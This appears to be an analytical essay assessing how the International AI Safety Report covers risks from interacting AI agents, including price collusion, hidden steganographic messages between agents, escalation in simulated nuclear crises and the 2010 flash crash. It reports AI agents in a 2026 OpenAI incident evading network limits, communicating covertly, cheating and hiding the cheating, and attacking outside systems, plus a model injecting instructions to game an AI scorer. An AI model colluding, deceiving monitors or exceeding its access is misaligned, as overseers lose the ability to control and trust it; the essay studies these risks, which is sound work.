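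Some of the high prices may have been mistakes. With the first prompt, prices sometimes exceeded the level a single owner of both companies would choose, so both would have earned more by charging less. To guard against incompetence, Fish and colleagues chose the model that had done best in a separate test with only one seller. They found that the agents tended to answer a competitor's price cut with lower prices for several periods, and a price rise with higher ones, which is how companies can sustain collusion without talking.

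The main limitation is that the market was simulated. In real markets, companies change their products, new competitors arrive, and managers may overrule an agent. The results still held when the researchers added random changes in demand, gave the companies unequal demand or used different kinds of pricing agents. A later version of the paper also found them with GPT-5.2, so they were not limited to a model from 2023.

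Agents can also collude without raising prices directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents competed in a market with several products. They chose how much of each product to sell, and those amounts determined the prices. The agents divided up the market by focusing on different products, so each faced less competition.

### Hidden messages

Everyone can see high prices, even if the reason for them is hidden. Collusion is harder for an overseer to detect when two agents exchange messages with a hidden meaning. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility. The technique, called steganography, conceals one message inside another that would look ordinary to a person reading the conversation.

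Motwani and colleagues set out formally what the agents and the overseer can each do, then examined whether advanced language models have the ability and the incentive to collude in secret. They also considered countermeasures and found that these have limits. The study provides little evidence of how often agents would hide messages in practice because, besides ability and incentive, they would need an opportunity and would have to understand each other's hidden meaning.

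The study does affect how to read a lack of recorded cases. Suppose a monitor notices one in 20 cases of secret collusion. If ten cases occurred, it would have about a 60% chance of missing all of them (0.95^10). An overseer whose monitor had recorded no cases would therefore have little reason to conclude that none had occurred.

### Whether "limited" was fair

Section 2.2.1 of the 2026 edition cites 16 works on interacting agents, but not Fish and colleagues or Motwani and colleagues. Both studies had been available for over a year and a half by that edition's cut-off, and the experiment on dividing up markets for over a year. The January 2025 edition, at least up to the end of its section on loss of control, makes no statement about collusion that either study could support.

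The edition's judgement holds up better for agents in use than for agents in experiments. The pricing paper's footnotes list Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu and airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, that had recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. These examples show that companies had begun to use such systems, but they do not show that the systems colluded. Fish and colleagues also cite two earlier empirical studies, by Assad and colleagues and by Musolff, to support the concern about pricing algorithms. Those studies predate the use of language models for pricing, and the edition had reason to treat them cautiously because, in its view, it is unclear how far findings about older software apply to current agents.

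Research published after the cut-off has not settled the question either. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Collusion could explain this, but so could an algorithm that is better at estimating what customers will pay. Researchers could compare markets where only one company uses AI pricing with markets where all companies do. If prices rise mainly in the second group, collusion is the more likely explanation.

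The edition applies "limited" too broadly, to collusion in general rather than only to collusion in deployed systems. It would have been more accurate to write that language-model agents had colluded in simulated markets and that nobody knew how often deployed agents did the same. This would have taken one more sentence and two or three more citations. Governments would also have learned that they needed to collect price data from real markets next.

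### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case outside an experiment happened after the edition came out. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps.

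The panel based its account on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files during the period examined. About 700 of these agents (58%) later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

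OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Agents that found one another formed a hierarchy in which a leading agent assigned jobs. Some risked their own chance of passing to try something that might help the others. One recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment but continued, citing "peers doing it" as one reason.

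These details are somewhat uncertain because the outside investigators spent six days on a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Axios reports that those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The message count is probably more reliable than any account of what the agents under investigation intended.

A similar case may have occurred on a German message board. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes 18,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Researchers believe the agents used the board to communicate while retrieving information from the web. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, considers this case less severe.

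### Whether it was collusion

SC Media UK calls the incident collusion in its headline, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The UN panel calls it misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals that conflicted with what people intended. Both descriptions can be true, since misaligned agents may work alone or together.

OpenAI meant the runs to stay separate, so the cooperation was unwanted, which makes it collusion under Hammond and colleagues' definition even though all the agents came from one developer. Similarly, the fishing agent that under-reports its neighbour's catch would still be colluding if one person owned both boats. The incident also fits the 2026 edition's narrower definition, because the agents concealed their cheating, shared the aim of beating the test and harmed an outside company. The pricing experiment fits that definition less well, since every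 price was public.

These agents looked more like an organisation than a single agent, which counts against the objection that copies of a model are one system and so cannot collude. They worked in separate runs, took on different roles and sometimes overruled one another. When one proposed using compromised access to contact a real person, another vetoed it and the first complied.

Because the agents shared an origin, they may also have shared a tendency to cheat. If so, many might have tried it even without contact, which would be a correlated failure. Contact let them share what they found, divide the work and accept individual losses for the group. The available figures don't show how much of the harm came from the common tendency and how much from the contact. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar agents that could and could not communicate.

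In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's emphasis on the models. They see a failure of corporate oversight and argue that the brief neglects established ways of holding companies liable. They are right that OpenAI was responsible for keeping the runs apart. The panel partly agrees. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), calls neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the immediate lesson.

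Better isolation would have removed the agents' opportunity to collude, but they would still have been ready to collude if given the chance. That readiness matters most where agents can't be isolated. A company can separate agents during a test, but a hospital's agent and a pharmacy's agent have to communicate to be useful.

### What the incident changes

The 2026 edition's statement about limited evidence described the situation in December 2025, so it could not have taken the incident into account. The statement no longer holds for collusion against overseers. Bengio stresses in the UN panel's press release that the incident happened in "a real system, not a laboratory". That is true in that nobody staged it to study collusion and an outside company suffered a real attack. But the agents were in training or under evaluation, so the incident doesn't show how agents behave when customers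 use them. It also doesn't show whether agents from competing companies would cooperate in this way, or whether pricing agents collude in real markets.

The incident also makes it harder to treat collusion only as a reliability problem. In its section on loss of control, the edition judges that current AI systems lack the capabilities needed for it, but it does not consider what a group of them could do by sharing knowledge and dividing the work. The incident did not meet the edition's definition of loss of control, because people stopped the activity. The UN panel's broader definition covers any case where people can't reliably steer an autonomous system, limit what it does or shut it down. The panel does not predict a severe case, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

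Of the edition's proposed remedies, the incident most supports monitoring how agents interact. A developer who checked each agent's record separately might see one agent writing a file and another reading one, without noticing that the file was a message. Monitoring interactions works only if the developer knows where to look, and these agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved.

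The incident gives less support to the idea that agents will report one another. Axios writes that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI and that investigators found none that did. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of alerting OpenAI, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000 (0.99^1,200). But the agents were not independent, because they had similar training and could see what the others were doing. A group of 1,200 may therefore have been little more likely to produce a report than a single agent. A developer who uses AI to oversee AI would need to test whether the overseer reports misconduct when the agents around it do not.

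## Escalation between agents

In escalation, each agent answers the other's move with a stronger one, and both end up worse off. This differs from the OpenAI incident, where the agents cooperated when they should have stayed apart. The International AI Safety Report series covers competition between AI developers and people using AI to attack one another, but the main text of the 2026 edition does not describe AI agents escalating against each other. Its example of conflict between agents is a mismanaged shared resource, which does not involve escalation.

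### Three kinds of contest

Words like "escalation" and "arms race" can refer to three different things.

- **A race to build AI.** One company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to four because a competitor is about to release a model. The competitor then cuts its own testing to two weeks.
- **People using AI in a conflict.** A state's hackers use a model to write code that breaks into another country's tax office, and that country's government orders a counterattack.
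- **Escalation between agents.** A bank's security agent notices a strange login from a payments company and scans the company's network. The company's agent takes the scan for an attack and blocks the bank. The bank's agent then freezes the company's accounts, and card payments stop before anyone at either firm has read an alert.

Only the last of these is a risk from interacting agents, because in the other two people decide how to respond.

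Whether a conflict between two agents escalates depends on how both respond. Suppose agent A answers each move with one 1.2 times as strong, and agent B answers with one 0.9 times as strong. Each full exchange multiplies the strength by 1.08 (1.2 × 0.9), so it doubles after nine exchanges. If A's factor were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the conflict would slowly subside. B can therefore be part of an escalating conflict even though a test of B alone would show that it always responds with a weaker move than the one it received.

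Agents can also escalate faster than people. Two agents that each respond in half a second complete nine exchanges in nine seconds, while diplomats who complete one exchange a week would need nine weeks.

### What the editions cover

Anyone repeating the search can search for "escalat", "arms race", "military", "war", "flash crash", "feedback loop" and "strategic". Short terms need a whole-word search, because "war" also appears in "software" and "arms" in "harms". The table lists the closest passages.

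| Place | Passage | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 edition, Chair's note | Developers' use of AI may affect how fast AI advances | Building AI |
| First Key Update, on cyberattacks | People working with AI are the main near-term threat | People using AI |
| 2026 edition, 1.3 | Feedback loops may arise when AI speeds up AI research | Building AI |
| 2026 edition, 2.1.3 | An "escalation" in attacks may reflect attackers' use of AI | People using AI |
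| 2026 edition, 2.2.2 | Strategic pressures affect where and when people deploy AI | Race to build and deploy AI |
| 2026 edition, 3.1 | Competition makes companies and countries trade safety for speed | Race to build AI |
| 2026 edition, 3.3 | Developers and attackers play "cat and mouse" over safeguards | People attacking AI systems |
| 2026 edition, 3.5 | Defensive AI tools may also help attackers | People using AI |

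The fullest passage on a race is in Section 3.1, where Bengio and colleagues explain that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Countries may face a similar choice, particularly if they believe others are not taking comparable safety measures. This resembles the lake example, because each side may lose by holding back alone. But a rule that made every company test for eight weeks would end the race without changing how the bank's agent responds to the payments company's agent.

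A race between organisations can make escalation between agents more likely. In section 2.2.2, Bengio and colleagues warn that organisations under pressure may spend less on safeguards, such as limits on what an AI system has permission to do. For example, a bank in a hurry might let its security agent freeze accounts without human approval. The section cites the January 2025 edition on the economic and strategic pressures behind such decisions, so the concern about races predates this edition.

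In section 2.1.3 of the International AI Safety Report, "escalation" refers to a rise in the number of attacks, not to two sides responding to each other. The word appears in a table of cyber threats, in a quote from an industry report. Attacks on people's online identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and the industry report suggests that attackers' growing use of AI may be one reason.

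The same section shows how a conflict between people using AI could become an escalation between agents. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving people only the critical decisions. Researchers have also found experimental malware that gets new code from an AI service while it runs, to evade antivirus software. Defenders are getting agents too, which find and repair software flaws. If both sides also automate the critical decisions, no person will be able to choose a milder response.

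Bengio and colleagues mainly ask whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. In the key information of section 3.5, they add that evidence on how offensive and defensive AI capabilities interact is limited. This is the closest they come to naming escalation as an evidence gap, but it concerns the balance between two sets of tools rather than a chain of responses between agents.

The other uses of "feedback loop" are less relevant to escalation between agents. Those in section 3.5 concern learning from incidents and improving society's defences. The word "strategic" can also be misleading, since section 2.2.1 refers to agents in "strategic or safety-critical settings", but its examples are financial services, energy management and scientific research.

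The earlier documents contain less about escalation. The contents list of Bengio's January 2025 edition has no heading on escalation, military use or an arms race. The count found no harm between agents, and therefore no escalation between them, on pages 25 to 109 of that edition or in either key update. Any further discussion of races is most likely in the January edition's Section 3.2.2, on societal challenges for risk management.

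### Whether the scope explains the silence on military AI

The 2026 edition does not discuss armed forces using AI in war. It covers state-linked hackers and the development of biological and chemical weapons, but not AI that advises commanders or helps to direct an attack.

The International AI Safety Report does not exclude military AI in its statement of scope or list it among its examples of omitted subjects. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act expressly excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

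The report covers only general-purpose AI, which partly explains why it does not discuss escalation between agents. A drone's targeting software may do only one task, which would put it outside the report's scope. A language model that advises a general during a crisis would fall within it, because the same model can also write code or summarise a novel.

Secrecy is another possible reason. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues note that data on states' use of AI is often classified. They still wrote seven pages on those weapons, using tests of harmless but similar tasks where they lacked direct evidence. They could have used simulated crises in the same way for military AI.

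Even if the report explicitly excluded military AI, that would not explain why it leaves out escalation between agents, since agents can also escalate in civilian settings like banking.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The most recent detailed evidence on escalation comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In it, Payne placed GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises totaling more than 300 turns. The simulation scored actions on a scale where 450 marked the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use, and 1,000 was a full strategic nuclear exchange.

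All three models made nuclear threats. They crossed the tactical threshold less often and rarely reached strategic war, but they differed greatly in how willing they were to use nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes all the models as "readily" crossing nuclear thresholds. That is fair for threats but too strong for actual use, at least without distinguishing between the models.

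In two cases, GPT-5.2 reached the highest score, 1,000 (full strategic war), without choosing it. It chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and a random element in the simulation then raised both to full strategic war. These cases do not show that the model was aiming for such a war, but they show how an agent can escalate far enough for an accident to start one.

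The models' behaviour when losing may be more important. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that they sometimes became less aggressive but never made even a symbolic concession. Payne suggests that training may have made it harder for the models to give in than to escalate, or that they may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. Letting a model concede in secret could help separate these explanations. If it still refused, reputation would be a less convincing explanation.

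This simulation came out in February 2026, after the edition's cut-off for evidence, so the edition's writers could not have used it, but earlier studies were available. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, each run by an agent based on the same language model. All five models they tested this way showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The agents tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This arms race was between agents, unlike the race between companies and countries in section 3.1.

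Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their responses. Comparing models with people is useful because some scenarios would push almost anyone towards force.

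Sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for all such studies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne ran every simulation in English, and asks whether cultural associations in another language, such as Japanese, could make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test covering escalation, proliferation and arms control, cites research showing that small changes in a prompt's format can alter a model's answers and that models can be inconsistent when they make military decisions in their own words. An escalation rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor estimate of the same model's rate with another.

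### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems drove one another's actions in US financial markets on 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

A large investor had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If trading doubled, it would try to sell twice as many.

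High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This made the market look busy even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program responded to the extra trading by selling faster.

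The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. The pause was too short for people to work out what had happened, but it interrupted the loop. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The regulators' account is incomplete. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders, and US authorities said he had contributed to the crash. The crash is also better described as a feedback loop between systems that each followed their own rules than as escalation in the strict sense, because neither the selling program nor the traders' computers were retaliating against an opponent.

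Those trading systems weren't general-purpose AI either, so they may be a poor guide to agents based on language models. A language model might detect that a falling price made no sense and stop selling, or it might generate a persuasive reason to continue. The case still shows that automated systems can turn a large order into a crash faster than people can intervene.

The 2026 edition has material that would have helped explain this. According to section 3.3, decisions sometimes happen too quickly for a person to oversee them, and section 2.2.2 includes financial systems among the critical environments in which an AI system might operate. In section 3.5, Bengio and colleagues say there is particularly little evidence on unexpected failures when AI systems interact with institutions such as financial systems. None of these passages mentions a flash crash or automatic pauses in trading.

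### Leaving escalation out or naming it as a gap

There were good reasons not to give escalation its own section. The direct evidence came from simulations, and a model may treat a simulated nuclear war as a story that needs a dramatic ending. The results also depended on the scenario and perhaps on the wording. The studies discussed here document no case of deployed language-model agents escalating against each other, and the flash crash involved simpler software. A confident warning based on this evidence could have led governments to prepare for the wrong problem.

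These are weaker reasons for leaving escalation out of the list of evidence gaps, which is for questions researchers cannot yet answer. Bengio and colleagues accept laboratory evidence for loss of control. They list collusion and correlated failure as gaps because the evidence is limited, and escalation qualifies for the same reason.

Agents' sensitivity to wording is another reason to name the gap. If a change of language or format can make an agent more aggressive, two organisations could each test an agent with their own prompts and find it restrained, yet the two agents could still escalate once connected.

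The report had grounds to name escalation as a risk. Rivera and colleagues had produced it with five models almost two years before the cut-off, and events in financial markets had shown how quickly automated systems can react to one another. A list of every imaginable failure would be useless to a government deciding what research to fund, but the report only needed to add "escalation" to the sentence that already names collusion and correlated failures. That would have pointed researchers towards questions they can test, such as whether agents still escalate when the prompts change, when they can concede in private, or when an automatic pause interrupts them.

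## Whether cooperative AI researchers changed the framing

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI agents can cooperate well and how their cooperation fails. Its researchers almost certainly supplied much of the 2026 edition's vocabulary for interacting agents. In section 2.2.1, Bengio and colleagues cite the Cooperative AI Foundation's classification five times, more than any other source. Six of the classification's 44 authors also contributed to the edition, one as a writer. There is much less evidence that these researchers changed the edition's framing, because it still treats interaction mainly as another way AI can be unreliable.

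### What the Foundation's paper proposed

The Cooperative AI Foundation released the paper on 19 February 2025, with authors from 30 institutions. It distinguishes three failure modes, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, from seven risk factors that can cause them. A single case may involve several risk factors. In a December 2023 talk, Hammond gave the example of a conflict that starts because the agents have different information, escalates as they react to each other, and continues because neither can make a believable promise to stop.

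The table compares the seven factors with section 2.2.1 of the 2026 edition, where most of the passages on interacting agents appear.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Trace in section 2.2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not | None |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour | Spreading errors and correlated failures |
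| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful habits | None |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | A remark that errors can "amplify" |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they commit themselves to threats | Only the titles of two cited works |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | A mention of "novel behaviours" |
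| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new ways to attack agents | One cited paper, on malicious instructions that spread |

The only factor the section explicitly discusses is network effects, though it does not use that name. Hammond and colleagues give three examples of this factor. Bengio and colleagues include two of them, error propagation and correlated failure, but not the third, a change in which agents are connected to which.

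Bengio and colleagues cite an article by Borch on high-frequency trading and the flash crash as a source on the use of agents in financial services. The article could have supported a sentence about feedback loops between automated systems, but the section mentions finance only as a setting where reliability matters.

These omissions can reasonably be defended, because a review of evidence may leave out a mechanism for which there is little evidence. Hammond and colleagues write that most of the dynamics they describe have not yet emerged, and that some, such as emergent agency, are hard to test even in simple settings.

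This defence is weaker for security and network effects, because the paper includes an experiment on each. For network effects, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, a new copy of the model answered ten questions about the original facts, and accuracy gradually fell. No agent was malicious or had been told to make a mistake. The 2026 edition cites other experiments on the spread of errors, so the omission of this one matters little.

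The security experiment would have added more. Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on texts mentioning that hidden instructions can manipulate language models. They asked it to write film reviews, which another model would score from 0 to 10. In about 4% of cases, the Llama model inserted an instruction that made the scorer award 1,000. When told that a person would score the reviews, it never tried this.

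The model was old, and its training data described the trick. But nobody told the model to use it, and the result concerns a real weakness of using AI to supervise AI. Section 2.2.1 cites the paper for other points but does not mention this result.

### Who worked on both documents

The table lists the people who co-wrote the Foundation's paper and also contributed to the 2026 edition. The affiliations come from Hammond and colleagues, because the 2026 edition gives none for its informal reviewers.

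| Person | Part in the Foundation's paper | Part in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon University | Adviser on all sections | Member of the writing group |
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon University | Adviser on four sections, including conflict | Senior adviser |
| Lewis Hammond, Cooperative AI Foundation and University of Oxford | Lead author | Informal reviewer |
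| Alan Chan, Mila and the Centre for the Governance of AI | Organiser and lead on governance | Informal reviewer |
| Chandler Smith, Cooperative AI Foundation | Organiser and editor | Informal reviewer |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | Adviser on the introduction and on safety | Informal reviewer |

None of the six is listed as a contributor to Bengio's January 2025 edition, the First Key Update or the Second Key Update. All six are first listed in February 2026, in the same document that describes the specific failures between agents.

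Of the 32 senior advisers to the January 2025 edition, nine had left by the 2026 edition, and Conitzer was the only new one.

The comparison is less reliable for reviewers. The 2026 edition names 71 informal reviewers, but the January 2025 edition has no such list and thanks only six individuals by name, so Hammond could have commented on the earlier draft without being named. At least two of his co-authors' employers reviewed the January 2025 edition: Google DeepMind, where seven of them worked, and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

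The first edition also had expertise in multi-agent systems. Nick Jennings of Loughborough University and Gopal Ramchurn of Responsible AI UK were senior advisers to both editions and both key updates. In 2004 they had written a review of trust in multi-agent systems with Huynh, which the 2026 edition cites in a passage on how far older research applies to agents based on language models. The subject still had only a limited place in the January 2025 edition, which suggests that having such experts as advisers was not enough to bring it into the report.

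### Timing

The first edition's text was complete eleven weeks before the Foundation's paper came out, so the published paper could not have influenced it. However, the paper appeared well before the second edition's cut-off for evidence.

However, the ideas were public much earlier. In the December 2023 talk, Hammond presented all three failure modes and eight risk factors. Seven of the eight correspond to those in the finished paper, which covers the other, problems with training data, under selection pressures. Hammond also gave a keynote on the forthcoming paper that year at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

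The paper may also have a link to the report series. Hammond expected to send out drafts before Christmas 2023 and planned to propose tests of interacting agents to the UK's new AI Safety Institute, which later helped run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The secretariat does not write the report, and proposing tests is different from commenting on a draft. Still, people close to the first edition could have known about the classification a year before the edition's text was finished.

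This makes the timing harder to interpret. If hearing about the ideas had been enough, they could have appeared in the first edition's section on reliability, which doesn't mention them. Publication may have mattered because it gave the writers a complete document to cite, and the new contributors may have mattered because they could point to it. But any other event between the two editions fits the dates equally well, including Google's release of a standard for communication between agents.

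### Shared wording and sources

The 2026 edition cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (reference 614) in the opening paragraph of section 2.2.1 for miscoordination, conflict and undesired collusion. The paper's abstract lists these terms in the same order, but this is weak evidence that the paper influenced the framing, since three terms can be arranged in only six ways.

The use of "conflict" is better evidence. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that other writers often use the word more narrowly, and explain that they chose it to distinguish this failure from miscoordination. The 2026 edition also uses the word broadly, since its only example under "miscoordination and conflict" is the mismanagement of a shared resource, which most people would not call a conflict.

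Both documents also describe the lake simulation by Piatti and colleagues in similar terms. Hammond and colleagues present it as a test of whether AI can balance "individual incentives against collective welfare", and the 2026 edition refers to a clash between individual incentives and collective welfare goals. These phrases are common in research on shared resources. The match is more interesting because both documents emphasise incentives, although Piatti and colleagues' results suggest that poor reasoning was also a major cause of failure.

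Even so, the example may instead have reached the writers through Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-author of the simulation study who has been a senior adviser to the series since the first edition.

The 2026 edition cites Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* for the claim that errors can spread between agents, although that paper is about deliberate attacks. Hammond and colleagues had already cited it for nearly the same claim, that small errors can compound in a network of agents. This suggests that the 2026 edition may have drawn on their work, because two reports are less likely to choose the same ill-fitting citation independently than the same apt one.

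The two documents also share some less obvious sources. Both cite a 2024 work by Camacho and colleagues on energy management. Both rely on a paper by Kolt about governing agents and one by Friedenberg and Halpern about blame when they discuss responsibility for harm. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but together they suggest that a writer consulted the Foundation's paper or that someone who knew its sources well helped with the draft.

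The Foundation's paper cannot be the source of all the evidence in section 2.2.1, which cites 15 other works on interacting agents. Seven date from before 2025, and Hammond and colleagues cite at least four of those. The other eight are dated 2025, and nearly all of them came out after the paper.

Bengio and colleagues rely on the paper most for their statement that some researchers have raised concerns about collusion and correlated failures. The paper is the only source they cite for this statement, and it is itself the evidence because it is where those researchers raised the concerns.

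A citation shows that the writers knew a work and considered it good support for a claim, but not whether they got the idea from that work or looked for a source after writing the sentence.

### Access to drafts

The six people had different opportunities to influence the text. Kasirzadeh was a member of the writing group and may have written some of it. Bengio and colleagues do not record who wrote which section, so her membership does not show that she worked on reliability. Section 2.2.1 cites three papers she co-wrote, including the Foundation's, but it also cites work by Sayash Kapoor and Stephen Casper, two other members of the group.

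Under the review process, senior advisers receive the consolidated draft, so Conitzer could comment on the whole edition. The informal reviewers' role is less clear because they are thanked by name, but the edition does not list the sections each one read or the changes they requested. Hammond may have suggested the paragraph on multi-agent systems, corrected an existing one, or commented on something else.

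The writing team also did not have to accept anyone's suggestions, so it could have rejected a strong comment from Hammond and added a paragraph in response to a brief one from someone outside cooperative AI.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the paper does not show whether cooperative AI researchers changed the framing, since it does not mention the International AI Safety Report. The announcement came out a year before the report's second edition, so it could not have described any exchange about that edition's draft.

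Earlier drafts would be much better evidence. If collusion was already in the draft that Hammond received, his review did not introduce it, though his paper still might have. If it first appeared in the next draft, after he had commented on that section, the case for his influence as a reviewer would be strong. Interviews with the lead writers could also help, though they may not remember where a phrase came from.

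The paper's influence is also different from that of other work by the same researchers. Bengio and colleagues cite three papers to support the point that monitoring how agents interact helps with oversight and the analysis of incidents. Alan Chan co-wrote all three, and Hammond co-wrote one. Chan's research might have shaped this passage even if the Foundation had never published its classification.

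### Other explanations

By 2026, companies were selling and using more systems in which agents work together. Bengio and colleagues report much greater commercial interest in agents since the previous edition, and they take their main example, a lead agent with subagents, from an Anthropic product. This growth explains well why the edition gives the subject its own headed paragraph, but not why it mentions collusion. Anthropic designed its agents to cooperate, and nothing in the example suggests that they cooperate against anyone.

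In 2025, other groups published studies of failed agent teams and spreading errors, which gave the writers results to report that a classification alone could not provide. These studies are probably the best explanation for the statements on error propagation. They explain the full set of terms less well, since Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common task and did not divide failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

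**New writers.** New writers could have brought in new subjects without help from cooperative AI researchers. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the January 2025 edition, and Sören Mindermann was its scientific lead. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing in 2026, and only 13 of the first edition's 28 writing-group members returned as writers. But Clare and Prunkl also led the two key updates, which have no passages on harm between agents. The updates were short and had narrower aims, so this absence is only moderate evidence against new writers as the explanation.

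These explanations are compatible with influence from the Foundation's paper, and all of these factors may have contributed. Products gave the writers a reason to cover interacting agents, new studies gave them results, and the paper gave them a way to name and sort the failures. Without the paper, the edition would probably still have discussed agents that pass on mistakes, but it might not have mentioned collusion.

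### A change of vocabulary or of framing

New terms change the framing of a problem only if they change what readers see as its cause and what they would do about it. One way to test this is to replace the terms with a vague phrase, such as "agents may interact badly", and check what else in the text would have to change.

Section 2.2.1 would change little without the vocabulary of cooperative AI researchers. The definition of reliability would stay the same, as would most of the methods for improving it, such as giving a model access to a database. But the list of evidence gaps would lose its warning about collusion, so the vocabulary has some practical value because it helps researchers and funders identify a specific question that needs an answer.

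Hammond and colleagues argue that agents that are each safe and faithful to their users can still cause a disaster together, so researchers need to study and test them as a group. The 2026 edition adopts part of this argument. It has a heading on the "new kinds of reliability failures" that multi-agent systems introduce, describes proposals to monitor interactions, and repeats the paper's concern that liability is hard to assign when several agents are involved.

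But the edition's definition of reliability leaves out the paper's most important case, conflict between agents that each do what their users want. The section also mentions efforts by the US standards agency, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute to improve AI testing, but describes none of them as testing several agents together.

The rules of the series explain some of these differences. Hammond and colleagues want governments to fund research on multi-agent risks, support testing agents together and consider restrictions on some systems. The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, so it could not have adopted these aims. But it can describe what researchers propose, as it does with monitoring, and it could have described proposals for multi-agent tests too.

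The series already included a general warning about interaction as a separate source of risk, in Bengio's January 2025 executive summary. The Foundation's paper probably helped turn that warning into a list of specific failures, which is an improvement for readers who reach section 2.2.1. The framing would have changed only if the edition had covered whether each safeguard still works when agents interact.
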